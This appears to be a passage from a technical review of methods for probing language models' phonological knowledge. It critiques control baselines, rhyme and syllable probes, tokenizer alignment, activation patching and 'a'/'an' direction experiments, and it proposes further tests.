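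Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, reject the whole distinction between extracting a property and learning the task. They treat probing as an estimate of how much information the representation $R$ contains about the property $T$:

$$I(T;R) = H(T) - H(T \mid R) \;\geq\; H(T) - H_q(T \mid R)$$

Here $H(T)$ is the uncertainty about the property before we know the representation, $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty that remains once we know it, and $H_q$ is what remains when we rely on a particular probe $q$. A better probe brings the right-hand side closer to the true value, so on this view researchers should always use the best probe they can find, however complex.

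The mathematics is sound, but the result is nearly trivial for phonology. If every word has a different vector, the vector identifies the word, and the word determines its pronunciation, apart from cases like "lead". Even an untrained model with random vectors therefore contains all the information. Pimentel and colleagues themselves prove a similar result for grammar. Under a mild assumption, BERT's representations contain exactly as much information about a sentence's grammar as the sentence does. They conclude that the field needs a formal definition of how easy a property is to extract. Until it has one, a reasonable substitute is to test whether a simple probe succeeds on words it hasn't seen, and whether it beats a control that lacks what the model is supposed to have learned.

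### What each control rules out

Liao and Shi's main control replaces every hidden state with random numbers. A probe trained on these should score at chance. If it doesn't, the procedure has a flaw, such as test items leaking into the training set. But random numbers contain no information about the word, so a probe trained on real hidden states can beat this control just by detecting the word's length, its last letter or how common it is.

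Their second control keeps the hidden states and randomises the labels. The probes again scored at chance, and Liao and Shi conclude that they "lack the capacity to memorize arbitrary labelings". This doesn't follow, because the test words in their syllable task are new. Hewitt and Liang point out that a probe can get random labels right only for words in its training set, and has to guess the rest. Hewitt and Liang's own test set contained many words from training. In Liao and Shi's task, any probe would score at chance on random labels, even one that had memorised the training set perfectly. The use of new words already protects their results from memorisation, and the random labels add little to that.

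*Probing via Prompting* (Li, Cotterell and Sachan, 2022) identifies another weakness of selectivity. A linear probe got 48.8 per cent of random part-of-speech labels right on GPT-2 but only 35.8 per cent on a copy with its parameters randomly reset. The control score therefore depends on the representation as well as the probe's capacity to memorise.

The randomly reset model is a third kind of control, and it is harder to beat. It has the same tokenizer and architecture as the trained model, so a probe can still use any information that the input carries before training. On the real part-of-speech labels, the linear probe reached 38.8 per cent on the reset GPT-2 and 89.6 on the trained model, while always choosing the most common tag would give 12.6. Chrupała, Higy and Alishahi (2020), in *Analyzing analytical methods*, made the same comparison for phonemes in models that process recorded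 speech. In one of their three models, a probe that identified the phoneme at a single moment did only slightly better on the trained version than on the untrained one. Earlier studies had reported phoneme probes on such models without this baseline. Goriely and Buttery included it for their phoneme language models, but Liao and Shi did not.

### Six models, three tasks

For rhyme, Liao and Shi used 200 rhyming and 200 non-rhyming pairs. They fed both words to the model and took the hidden state of the last token. For the other two tasks, they used the 2,000 words described above. The table gives accuracy in per cent for rhyme and R-squared for the other tasks. "Best" is the highest score across the six depths. Choosing the highest score slightly inflates every row, including the control.

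| | Rhyme, embeddings | Rhyme, best | Rhyme, last layer | Transcription, best | Transcription, last layer | Syllables, best | Syllables, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 56.0 | 71.0 | 70.5 | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.27 | 0.17 |
| GPT-2 | 63.4 | 66.2 | 61.6 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| GPT-neo 2.7B | 68.2 | 72.4 | 67.0 | 0.15 | 0.13 | 0.66 | 0.49 |
| Mistral 7B | 64.5 | 80.8 | 74.7 | 0.32 | −0.09 | 0.58 | 0.31 |
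| Llama 3 8B | 71.4 | 80.7 | 78.4 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 72.5 | 79.8 | 74.9 | 0.39 | 0.19 | 0.71 | 0.62 |
| Random embeddings | 48.8 | 51.7 | 50.8 | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.00 | −0.02 |

Liao and Shi write that Mistral is the best model at transcription, but Llama 3.1 does clearly better in their table, scoring 0.39 against Mistral's 0.32. The larger models generally do better, though GPT-2 beats Mistral at counting syllables.

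At the embedding layer, shown in the first column, the model hasn't yet combined any tokens, so the last token's vector contains nothing about the first word of the pair. A probe that receives only "kite" can't distinguish a pair that began with "night" from one that began with "cake". It should score 50 per cent, yet on Llama 3 it scored 71.4.

The likely explanation is that the second words in the rhyming pairs differ as a group from those in the non-rhyming pairs, and length seems to be part of the difference. BERT's tokenizer normally ends every input with the same marker, whose embedding varies only with its position, so at this layer a probe can learn from it only how many tokens came before. When Liao and Shi split the words into letters, that number depended on the length of the pair, and the probe on BERT's embeddings scored 68.6 per cent. The score was the same whether they separated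 the letters with slashes, commas or dots, as one would expect if the probe could use only length.

The baseline for Llama 3 is therefore at least 71 per cent, not 50. Its best score, 80.7 per cent at a depth of 20 per cent, improves on this by about nine points, and GPT-2's best score is an improvement of less than three. Even these gains may overstate the evidence that the models represent rhyme, since later layers could make the second word's telltale features easier for a linear probe to use. A better test would reuse the same words in both groups. For example, the rhymes "night"–"kite" and "soap"–"hope" can be rearranged into the non-rhymes "night"–"hope" and "soap"–"kite". No weighted sum of clues about the separate words could classify all four pairs correctly, so a linear probe could succeed only if the model had already compared the two words.

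The transcription scores are hard to interpret for a different reason. Liao and Shi numbered the 39 phonemes of ARPAbet and represented each word as eight numbers, with zeros after the last phoneme. If the numbering is alphabetical, "cat" (K AE T) becomes 20, 2, 31, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0. The regression treats these numbers as quantities. With that numbering, mistaking B (7) for P (27) counts as a large error although the sounds are very similar, while mistaking B for the vowel AY (6) counts as a very small one. If K and AE are equally likely, the probe minimizes its expected error by predicting 11, the number of another vowel.

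The zeros are also a problem. In the last few positions, most of the variation is between zero for short words and larger numbers for long ones, so a probe that detects only word length will get a positive R-squared. A score of 0.39 may therefore reflect word length much more than pronunciation. Liao and Shi chose regression to keep the probe simple, but a separate linear classifier for each position would have avoided the arbitrary distances between phonemes. Word length is also an obvious clue to syllable counts, but they report no baseline that predicts the counts from the number of letters.

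### Tokens, letters and syllables

Liao and Shi are mainly interested in tokenization, and their best evidence comes from a rhyme experiment in which they put slashes between the letters, so that "boy" became "b/o/y", and repeated the probing on the same word pairs. Llama 3's score 20 per cent of the way through its layers rose from 80.7 to 85.4. GPT-2's best-layer score rose from 66.2 to 79.1, and GPT-neo's from 72.4 to 83.9. Mistral gained only two points, and the slashes slightly lowered the score at Llama 3's last layer.

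The words are the same in both conditions, so differences in frequency can't explain the gain, though they could when Suvarna and colleagues compared whole words with split ones. Two versions of ByT5, a model that reads text byte by byte, also fit the pattern. With 300 and 580 million parameters, they scored 80.1 and 81.0 per cent, about the same as the models of 7 and 8 billion parameters on normal text. But the slashes make the letters explicit, so the probe may be detecting better information about spelling or length rather than sound.

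For syllables, Liao and Shi measured how badly a tokenizer's divisions match the syllables of a word. A word of $n+1$ letters has $n$ places where a division could fall. Let $b_i$ be 1 if the tokenizer divides the word at place $i$ and 0 if not, and let $c_i$ be the same for syllables. The syllabification–tokenization alignment distance (STAD) is the share of places where the two disagree:

$$\text{STAD} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} |b_i - c_i|$$

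"Musical" has the syllables mu-si-cal, but Llama 3's tokenizer divides it as mus-ical. The two divisions disagree at three of the six places between letters, so the STAD is 0.5.

They then compared 1,000 aligned words (a STAD of 0) with 1,000 misaligned ones (a STAD above 0.25), separately for each model. For syllable counting in Llama 3.1, the probe at a depth of 20 per cent had an R-squared of 0.94 on the aligned words and 0.78 on the misaligned ones. The other models show similar gaps, except BERT, where the result depends on the layer.

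But when the STAD is 0, a word has exactly as many tokens as syllables, so a probe can count syllables perfectly by counting tokens. BERT's embedding layer again shows this, with an R-squared of 0.999 for the aligned words, even though the end marker's embedding there contains no information about a word except its number of tokens. GPT-neo, which also adds position to its embeddings, reached 0.95 at the same layer. GPT-2 also adds position but scored 0.03, which is hard to explain. The gap between the two groups is therefore not evidence that models represent the sounds of aligned words better.

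The gap is much smaller in transcription (0.39 against 0.35 for Llama 3.1 at its best layer), which is less exposed to this shortcut. Token counts may explain some of this gap too, through the zeros. The two groups also contain different words. Liao and Shi used a database of related words across languages and found that misaligned words have more foreign relatives on average. "Musical", for example, is related to Czech *muzikál* and Turkish *müzikal*. They conjecture that the varied spellings of such words lead tokenizers to divide them oddly, but acknowledge that their evidence is correlational. Borrowed words may simply be harder to pronounce from their spelling, however the tokenizer divides them.

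### Do middle layers show that prompts underestimate knowledge?

In most of the models, the probes did best somewhere between 20 and 60 per cent of the way through the layers and worse at the end. Liao and Shi, citing Hu and Levy, take this as a sign that prompted tests "may underestimate the phonological knowledge present in LMs". The idea is that a model's answer comes from its last layer, where some of the information has faded.

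For rhyme in Llama 3, the fall is from 80.7 to 78.4 per cent, which is well within the margin of error. Each test set has 80 pairs, so the standard error of a score near 80 per cent is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{80}} \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 points. Averaging over ten divisions helps, but they all come from the same 400 pairs, so the error can't fall much below the 2 points that one would get from testing on all 400 once. For the same reason, the significance tests that Liao and Shi ran across the ten repetitions overstate how certain the differences are. Still, the decline is real for the models as a group. It appears in all six for syllable counts, and Mistral's transcription score drops from 0.32 to below zero.

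But conclusions about prompts don't follow directly from this. At the last layer, the hidden state of "musical" is used to predict the next word, which rarely depends on how many syllables "musical" has. If a question follows, the model computes its answer at a later token, where it can draw on the hidden states of "musical" in the middle layers. Information that has faded by the last layer may therefore still reach the answer from an earlier one.

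Accuracy is also a poor guide to which layer represents a property best. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored 97.2 per cent on ELMo's first layer and 96.6 on its second, but selectivity rose from 26.0 to 31.4. Probes could identify individual words more easily from the first layer, which may have made up for a weaker representation of grammar.

A direct check would be to prompt the same models on the same items. Liao and Shi did this with Llama 3, Llama 3.1 and Mistral, as a baseline for a fine-tuning method, but they show the scores only in a chart and don't compare them with the probes' scores. Two of the tasks would be hard to compare, because they scored the prompted answers by exact counts and by the share of wrong phonemes, not by R-squared. Rhyme accuracy is comparable in principle, but the probe learned from 320 labelled pairs, while the prompted models had no examples. The probe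 could also have learned whatever distinguishes the second words of rhyming pairs. If it beat the prompts by ten points, this training might explain the whole difference.

Liao and Shi found that putting slashes between the letters raised the probes' rhyme scores in nearly every case but did not reliably improve the models' prompted answers. Because of this gap, they may be right that prompts underestimate what these models have learned, but the pattern across layers is weak evidence for it.

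### Separating sound from spelling

Controls that use random numbers or random labels do not rule out the most obvious rival explanation, which is that the probe is detecting spelling. Words that sound alike are mostly spelled alike, and models learn a lot about spelling, so a probe meant to detect sound may be detecting letters. A probe that had learned only to detect a final "t" would do much better on a rhyme test than on random labels. High selectivity is therefore not enough to show that a model encodes phonology, although *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review of methods for studying models' internal workings, takes it to mean that a representation genuinely encodes the property in question.

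Using the last token, as Liao and Shi do, may even make letters easier for the probe to detect. Sato and Sasano found that a classifier identified the letters in a token 86.2 per cent of the time when the token continued a word and 75.3 per cent when it began one. They attribute this to rules of English spelling. For example, "tch" tends to follow a short vowel, so the start of a word limits what the rest can be. When the tokenizer splits a word, the last token always continues it and contains the letters that matter most for rhyme.

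The usual remedy is to choose items in which spelling and sound disagree. Liao and Shi's rule about the last three letters of rhyming pairs removes the easiest spelling clue but leaves weaker ones, since "night" and "kite" still share an "i" and a "t". They describe no corresponding rule for the non-rhyming pairs. If the words in most of those pairs have dissimilar spellings, a probe could do fairly well by checking for shared letters. Including enough non-rhyming pairs like "cough" and "tough" would prevent this.

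Kim and Lee dealt with the problem more thoroughly. They trained their probe for "a" and "an" on regular words (nearly 9,000 for Llama 3.2 3B) and tested it only on exceptions such as "hour", which a rule based on first letters always gets wrong. The probe classified all 41 exceptions correctly for Llama, 39 of 41 for Qwen2.5 and 49 of 50 for Gemma 3. These words aren't all independent, because "honor" and "honors" count separately and most exceptions belong to a few types, such as a silent "h" or a "u" pronounced "you". Even so, first letters are unlikely to explain the results.

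The same design would work for rhyme. One could train a probe on pairs like "night" and "light" or "night" and "banana", then test it on pairs like "night" and "kite" or "cough" and "tough".

When researchers can't find enough exceptions, they can use a control that preserves the confound. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses one outside phonology. Its probes predict whether a hidden state copied from a model's written reasoning will help the model answer a question directly. States from early in the reasoning help more often, so a probe could succeed just by detecting a state's position. One control therefore shuffles labels only among states at the same position. A probe that relied on position alone would do as well on the shuffled labels as on the real ones, but all 50 main probes did better on the real ones. For syllables, researchers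 could likewise shuffle the counts among words with the same number of letters and tokens.

### Probing for features of phonemes

Spelling is not a problem if the model never receives any. In *Probing Subphonemes in Morphology Models*, Astrach and Pinter (2025) trained small models on IPA transcriptions in seven languages. These were not general language models but inflection models, which produce a required form of a word, such as "hugged" from "hug" and the instruction "past tense".

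Astrach and Pinter also avoided arbitrary phoneme numbers by describing each phoneme with features that linguists use, such as whether the vocal cords vibrate (voicing) or whether the lips are rounded. Each feature has the value plus, minus or "irrelevant". With this coding, /b/ and /p/ differ in voicing but share almost all other features, and a probe can test for each feature separately.

Their probe is a small neural network, so it could memorise. To allow for this, they scored it by description length, which measures how many bits one would need to transmit the labels to someone who already has the embeddings. The probe trains on a first portion of the data and predicts the next, then trains on both and predicts the one after, and so on. Poor predictions cost more bits, and a probe that needs many examples before it predicts well pays for that too. If $L$ is the total for $n$ labels with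 $K$ possible values, the compression score is

$$C = \frac{n \log_2 K}{L}$$

A score of 1 means that encoding the labels using the embeddings takes as many bits as treating all values as equally likely, and a score of 2 means that it takes half as many. With shuffled labels, every score was below 1.

The scores for real labels varied by language, mostly in ways that make linguistic sense. In Turkish, some consonants lose their voicing at the end of a word, so "kebab" is *kebap*, but the "b" returns when an ending is added. Voicing scored relatively high in the Turkish embeddings, as did the feature that separates consonants like /b/ and /p/ from those like /s/. Length in Hungarian scored highest. Nearly every sound in Hungarian has a long and a short version, and endings often turn one into the other.

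Turkish and Hungarian also have vowel harmony, which requires the vowels of a word to agree in certain features. These features didn't stand out in the embeddings of single phonemes. Astrach and Pinter looked for harmony in the layers above by running invented words through the model and training probes to tell from its hidden states whether a word's vowels agreed. The probes scored high, which fits the fact that harmony depends on several vowels at once. But the hidden states together cover every phoneme of the word, so a neural network used as a probe could compare the vowels itself. Shuffling the labels can't rule this out, but training the same probes on an untrained copy of the model would give some idea of how much they contributed.

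Astrach and Pinter expected phonological features to emerge because inflection requires them. But when they trained models only to copy words, the phoneme embeddings scored as high as those from the inflection models or higher, which they suggest is due to noise in the data. Another possible reason is that copying exposes a model to enough sound patterns in whole words for it to learn which phonemes behave alike, even though it never has to change one into another.

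## Changing a representation to see whether the model uses it

A linear probe can find information in a hidden state even when that information doesn't affect what the model writes. Later layers multiply the numbers in a hidden state by fixed weights, and a combination of numbers that those weights map to zero has no effect on the output, however easily a probe can detect it. A hidden state can contain such information because it is correlated with something the model does use.

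A simple example is completing a string of nested brackets, such as "([{}])", which requires identifying which kind of bracket to close next but not counting how many are open. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained small models on this task and found that probes could still estimate the number of open brackets from the hidden states. Removing this information did not lower accuracy on the harder versions of the task, but blocking the model's access to the bracket it had to match lowered accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Further interventions suggested that the removed directions help the model find the matching bracket, so calling them unused would be slightly too strong.

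To remove a property, researchers take the direction that a probe has found for it, written as a list of numbers $\mathbf{d}$ with length 1. The hidden state's component along this direction is $\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{d}$, and subtracting it gives

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - (\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d}$$

The probe now gives the same answer for every word. Another probe may still find the property along a different direction, so researchers can repeat the procedure until no linear probe does better than guessing.

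Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, removed information from BERT's last layer and measured how well the model could still fill in hidden words. A probe correctly identified whether a word began a phrase 85.5 per cent of the time, compared with 59.3 per cent for always giving the more common answer. Yet removing this information lowered BERT's accuracy only from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent. Removing parts of speech, such as noun and verb, lowered it from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent. This meant removing 240 directions, enough to damage the hidden state whatever they contained, so the researchers also tried removing 240 random directions. Accuracy then fell only to 54.6 per cent, which means that most of the loss came from removing the part-of-speech information. BERT may still use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, since changing the last layer can't affect what those layers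 have already computed.

Rhyme gives a similar result. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, gave models the first line of a couplet, such as "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and trained probes to predict the word that would end the second line. In the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models, the probes predicted this word better from the hidden state at the line break than from those of the words that followed. Ma and Rui then used activation patching: they copied hidden states from the model's run on a prompt ending in "fear" into its run on the "fright" prompt, and counted how many continuations rhymed with "fear". The table gives the percentages for five such pairs of prompts, with the hidden states replaced at every layer.

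| | Replaced at the last word of the line | Replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

All three models encode information about the rhyme at the line break, but only Gemma relies on it. The other two can attend directly to "fright" when producing a rhyme, so the copy at the line break makes little difference. Ji and colleagues found that Mandarin tone was easy to decode, but that steering it changed a model's output much less than steering initial consonants or finals (the rest of the syllable).

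### When an intervention creates its own effect

An intervention can also make a model appear to use a direction that it normally doesn't. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, showed that changing part of a hidden state can activate a pathway that is dormant in ordinary use. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) discusses a toy network that illustrates this. The network copies its input $x$ into the first and third numbers of a three-number hidden state and leaves the second at 0, giving $(x, 0, x)$. Its output is twice the second number plus the third, so it equals $x$ and doesn't depend on the first number.

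Suppose a researcher suspects that the direction $(1,1,0)$ carries the input. Changing the input from 0 to 1 changes the hidden state by $(1,0,1)$, and the part of this change along the suspected direction is

$$\frac{(1,0,1)\cdot(1,1,0)}{2}\,(1,1,0) = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}, \tfrac{1}{2}, 0\right)$$

Adding only this part raises the output by $2 \times \tfrac{1}{2} = 1$, the same amount as changing the whole input. But the effect comes entirely from the second number, which stays at zero without intervention. A researcher who searches for the direction that changes the output most can easily find one like this. The risk is lower when the direction comes from a separate source, such as a probe, and when other evidence supports the pathway.

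### Replacing a vowel in Llama

McLaughlin and colleagues applied these methods to rhyme in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They trained a linear probe to predict which of 44 English phonemes a word contains from the word's embedding. The probe identified the correct phonemes for about 96 per cent of single-token words, compared with 42 per cent for the same kind of probe on random embeddings.

The figure for random embeddings is surprisingly high. Random embeddings contain nothing about a new word's pronunciation, so a probe should rarely get all the word's phonemes right. McLaughlin and colleagues mention no separate set of test words, so the probe may have memorised many of the words it was tested on. Some of the 96 per cent may come from memorisation too. The large gap between the two figures still shows that real embeddings contain information that helps the probe, but a control with random numbers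 can't rule out that this information is about spelling.

The probe has one set of weights for each phoneme, and McLaughlin and colleagues treated each set as that phoneme's direction. To change the vowel of a word with embedding $E$, they subtracted the direction of its own vowel, $\xi$, and added that of another, $\mu$:

$$E' = E + c(\mu - \xi)$$

The number $c$ sets the size of the change. The model was then asked for words that rhyme with the altered word. For "leet" (/liːt/), increasing $c$ moved the model's suggestions from words with the vowel of "feet" to words with the vowel of "bet".

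This shows that the model uses the directions when it rhymes, but not that they represent sound alone. Most English words with the vowel of "feet" contain "ee" or "ea", and most with the vowel of "bet" contain a single "e". The change may therefore have made "leet" more like the written word "let", which the model would already rhyme with "bet". One could test this on words with unusual spellings, such as "said", which has the vowel of "bet" but no "e". If the directions represent sounds, replacing that vowel with the vowel of "feet" should still produce rhymes such as "need".

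A small change along one of these directions, intended to replace one vowel with another, can also introduce a third. When McLaughlin and colleagues moved "store" slightly towards the vowel of "bet", the model suggested words with the vowel of "feet". The same happened with other words that share the vowel of "store". They take such patterns as a sign that the embeddings represent vowels in relation to one another.

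### The head that carries the sound

McLaughlin and colleagues next looked for the parts of the model that carry information about the word's sound to the place where it chooses a rhyme. The main candidates were the attention heads, which each pass information from earlier tokens to later ones. They ran the model once with "clean", where its first choice was "keen", and once with "track", where its first choice was "back". They then copied the output of one component at a time from one run into the other and measured how far this shifted the model's preference between "keen" and "back". On their scale, 0 means no shift and 1 means a complete shift.

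Averaged over such pairs, head 13 in layer 12 scored 0.48. The next highest component scored 0.19, and the average was 0.002. At the end of the prompt, this head attends to the word that needs a rhyme. The researchers converted the head's output directly into a ranking of tokens to see what information it passes on. For "plush", the top tokens included an Arabic one pronounced "sh", for "clean" a Hindi one pronounced "een", and for "grab" a Japanese one pronounced "bu". These tokens share sounds with the English words but no letters, so they are better evidence than the probe's score that the model represents sound. However, they are selected examples, and the model could have learned the correspondences from names written in several scripts.

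In a check of 100 runs, McLaughlin and colleagues counted the head's output as coherent if at least five of its top ten tokens sounded like the rhyme. The model had a correct rhyme among its ten most likely answers in 55 runs, and the head's output was coherent in all of them. In 25 runs the output was coherent but the model found no rhyme, and in 18 the output was not coherent and the model found no rhyme. (The published figures add up to 98.) Coherent output therefore seems necessary but not sufficient for finding a rhyme, although a head that merely reflected whether the model had recognised the word's sound would produce the same pattern.

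Two heads in layer 14 attended to nearly the same tokens. With all three heads disabled, the model could no longer give a rhyme as a single token and instead started with a letter and added an ending, as in "l" and "ush". Leaving any one of the three active restored its normal rhyming. Someone who disabled only the highest-scoring head would probably have seen no effect and concluded that the head didn't matter. When a model has several routes to the same information, a test that removes only one can badly underestimate how much the model uses that information.

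The researchers also used this head's outputs to map the phoneme directions in two dimensions. Front vowels, such as those of "feet" and "bet", fell mostly on one side and back vowels, such as that of "boot", on the other, roughly as in a phonetician's chart. A few were out of place, including the vowel of "sit". Letters alone would not obviously produce this arrangement, but mapping the directions does not test whether the model uses their positions.

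### One direction for "a" and "an"

Kim and Lee designed their study of "a" and "an" to rule out spelling and memorised phrases as explanations. Their probe, trained on regular words, correctly classified all 41 exceptions, such as "hour", in Llama 3.2 3B. They labelled only tokens that follow "a" or "an" at least 30 times in a sample of Wikipedia, and that follow the same one at least 95 per cent of the time.

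They next removed the probe's direction from every embedding, using the formula above, and trained a second classifier on what was left. On the regular words in Llama, it was right 40.8 per cent of the time, while classifiers trained on shuffled labels averaged 61.2 per cent. It probably fell below chance because the researchers had used the same words to choose the direction they removed. A small neural network also scored close to chance on the exceptions. The results were similar in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3, so nearly all the information these methods can detect lies along one direction.

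The second classifier's failure is surprising because a vowel letter always goes with "an" in the regular words, so the classifier could have succeeded just by detecting vowel letters. This suggests either that the embeddings have no separate direction for vowel letters, or that removing the first direction also removed the information about them.

To test whether the models use the direction, Kim and Lee invented nouns that exist only as embeddings. For each of the three models, they drew 500 random embeddings $\mathbf{z}$ from a distribution with the same mean and spread as those of real words. They removed each one's component along the direction $\mathbf{d}$ and added back an amount of their choice, $\alpha$:

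$$\mathbf{z}(\alpha) = \mathbf{z} - (\mathbf{z}\cdot\mathbf{d})\,\mathbf{d} + \alpha\,\mathbf{d}$$

All versions of one invented noun are therefore identical except for $\alpha$. The researchers used 30 values of $\alpha$, from beyond the average for consonant-initial words to beyond the average for vowel-initial ones. They put the noun into a Chinese sentence meaning "I saw a ...", because Chinese doesn't distinguish "a" from "an", and asked the model for an English translation. They then compared the probabilities of "a" and "an" after the words "I saw" in the translation.

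When the representation was set to the consonant average, the models chose "a" for almost all the invented nouns, and when it was set to the vowel average, they chose "an" for most. The weaker preference for "an" fits with "a" being much more common in English.

### Predicting the noun before the article

When a model writes English itself, it has to choose the article before it produces the noun. Work on rhyme suggests that models can plan a later word. *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier experiment in which Claude 3.5 Haiku followed a line ending in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". The model already had a representation of "rabbit" at the line break. When researchers suppressed that representation, the new line often ended in "habit" instead, and the words leading up to it changed too. Maar and colleagues point out that this evidence comes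 from a few examples of one closed model's behavior.

Kim and Lee looked for such a forecast at the point where the model chooses the article. For each layer $\ell$, they trained a linear map from the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_\ell$ at this point to the final hidden state one token later, from which the model predicts the noun or adjective after the article:

$$F_\ell(\mathbf{h}_\ell) = W_\ell\,\mathbf{h}_\ell + \mathbf{b}_\ell$$

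In late layers, the word that actually followed was among the map's top five predictions about 90 per cent of the time. These were easy cases, because the researchers kept only examples in which the model's top prediction was correct for both the article and the next word. But the map did much worse at randomly chosen positions in the text, even though the researchers applied the same filter there.

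They then carried the direction $\mathbf{d}$ back through the map to the point before the article:

$$\mathbf{s}_\ell = \frac{W_\ell^{\top}\mathbf{d}}{\lVert W_\ell^{\top}\mathbf{d} \rVert}$$

In 1,000 examples where the model preferred "a", the researchers set the hidden state's component along $\mathbf{s}_\ell$ to the average for "an", and did the opposite in 1,000 examples where it preferred "an". At the best layer in each model, this reversed between about 84 and 90 per cent of the choices, with 86.1 per cent reversed in Llama 3.3 70B.

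The reversals alone don't establish Kim and Lee's conclusion that the models predict the noun and choose the article by the noun's first sound. A hidden state that is about to produce "an" also predicts a word that goes with "an", because such a word will follow. The map could learn this connection even if the model had chosen the article for some other reason. Carrying $\mathbf{d}$ back through the map would then give a direction that represents little more than "about to write 'an'", and moving the hidden state along it would change the article. This explanation also fits the results from the 70-billion-parameter model, where reversals were frequent only in the final layers, later than the forecast appeared.

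Better evidence comes from experiments that change the model's representation of the expected noun. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, gave Qwen-3 models prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the natural continuation is "an accountant". They used auxiliary networks to divide the models' activity into features, each of which mostly responds to one concept, and found features for "accountant" before the model produced the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely where the model had chosen the right article, and increasing them fivefold made "an" more likely where it had chosen the wrong one. Increasing random features had no such benefit. The effects became much weaker when Hanna and Ameisen held all other features fixed, so the noun features seem to work partly through intermediate features that promote the article.

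Maar and colleagues changed the expected noun in question answering. They took the average difference between the hidden states for questions with two different answers, such as "eye" and "heart", and added it to the hidden state at the question mark. This changed the noun the models gave and shifted the article before it in the matching direction. Together, these experiments make it likely that models choose articles by looking ahead, even if that mechanism only partly explains Kim and Lee's reversals.

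Predicting a noun before writing its article is a separate skill from knowing which article the noun takes. In Hanna and Ameisen's examples, the two smallest Qwen-3 models always predicted "a", and only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an". A model that writes "a accountant" may have learned which article "accountant" takes but failed to predict the noun in time. Comparing the probabilities of "a" and "an" before a noun therefore also involves a task demand unrelated to sound, even though the prompt contains no question. Kim and Lee's translation test reduces this problem because the noun is already in the Chinese sentence.

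### The same method in four other languages

Kim and Lee repeated the experiment with invented nouns in Korean, Turkish, French and Italian, using a different model for each. In all four languages, moving a noun's representation along the direction learned for that language shifted the model towards the matching form. In Korean and Turkish, the noun comes before the ending that depends on it, so the model doesn't have to predict the noun. In French and Italian, the article comes first, so they also repeated the forecast and reversal experiments. The percentages below show how often the following word was among the map's top five, how often this happened at random positions, and how often the intervention reversed the choice.

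| Language | Forms | What the choice depends on | Forecast | Random positions | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Korean | *-eul* or *-reul*, marking an object | whether the noun ends in a consonant | – | – | – |
| Turkish | *-de/-te* or *-da/-ta*, "at" | whether the last vowel is front or back | – | – | – |
| French | *le/la* or *l'*, "the" | whether the word begins with a vowel | 94.8 | 57.0 | 74.9 |
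| Italian | *un* or *uno*, "a" | the consonants at the start of the word | 91.4 | 36.9 | 66.3 |

These results show that the method works beyond English, but they are weaker evidence about sound because Korean and Turkish spelling shows the relevant property almost perfectly. Kim and Lee also don't describe any test in these languages on words where spelling and form conflict, as in English "hour". A direction that represents the last letter of a Korean noun would produce the same shift as one that represents its last sound.

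### Why the same direction barely affects answers about sound

Kim and Lee asked the models whether each of the same invented English nouns began with a vowel sound and, in a second version of the yes-or-no question, whether it began with a consonant sound. If the answers depended on $\mathbf{d}$, moving a noun's representation from the consonant average to the vowel average should have made "yes" steadily more likely in the vowel version and less likely in the consonant version. The effects were inconsistent and much weaker than those on the article. Kim and Lee infer that the models use phonological information when writing but do not reliably use it when asked about sounds.

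That conclusion depends on what the direction represents. Its labels come from article use, so it may represent "takes 'an'" and nothing about sound. The exceptions can't rule this out, because "hour" both takes "an" and begins with a vowel sound. If the direction represents only the article, there is no particular reason to expect the model's answers about sound to depend on it, and we learn little from the experiment about whether the model can use its knowledge of sound in an answer.

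It is also unclear whether these models can answer the question for ordinary words, because Kim and Lee report no scores for words such as "apple" and "banana". The three models have only 1 to 3 billion parameters, and Hu and Frank found that the demands of prompting reduce small models' performance most. If a model outputs "yes" about as often for "banana" as for "apple", no change to an invented noun is likely to improve its answers.

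The invented nouns may themselves be a poor basis for an answer. Asked about "banana", a model could rely on the first letter or on what it has read about the word's pronunciation. An invented noun has no spelling, and no text describes how to say it. Kim and Lee's checks also show that the embeddings are unusual. In Llama, they lie as far from the average noun-like token as real words do, but their similarity to the nearest token in the vocabulary averages 0.23, compared with 0.68 for real words, where 1 means pointing in the same direction. Using invented nouns helps when testing articles because the model can't rely on memory, but it also removes most of the information the model would normally use to answer an explicit question.

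The missing spelling explains why a model might find the question hard, but not why it fails to infer the noun's first sound from the article. An English speaker who learned only that people say "an" before an unknown noun could infer that it begins with a vowel sound. A model that connected the article with the sound could do the same, since the invented nouns contain enough information for the models to choose the article.

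Four further experiments on the same models would help to separate these explanations:

1. **Ask the question about real words, including the exceptions.** Scores near chance would mean that the models can't answer it at all. Correct answers for "banana" and "apple" but wrong ones for "hour" and "university" would suggest that they answer from spelling.
2. **Ask whether each invented noun takes "a" or "an".** If these answers follow the direction while answers about sound do not, the direction probably represents the article. If neither follows it, the difficulty lies in answering questions about invented nouns, whatever the topic.
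3. **Move real words along the direction.** An altered "apple" keeps the rest of its embedding, including most of what the model has learned about its spelling. If the model starts to write "a apple" but still answers that the word begins with a vowel sound, the two responses depend on different information even when the usual cues are available.
4. **Find a direction for the answers.** Researchers could train a probe to predict the model's own answers about real words, and then move the invented nouns along that direction. If this changed the answers but not the article, the model would have separate representations for the two tasks. If it changed neither, invented nouns would be unsuitable for the question.

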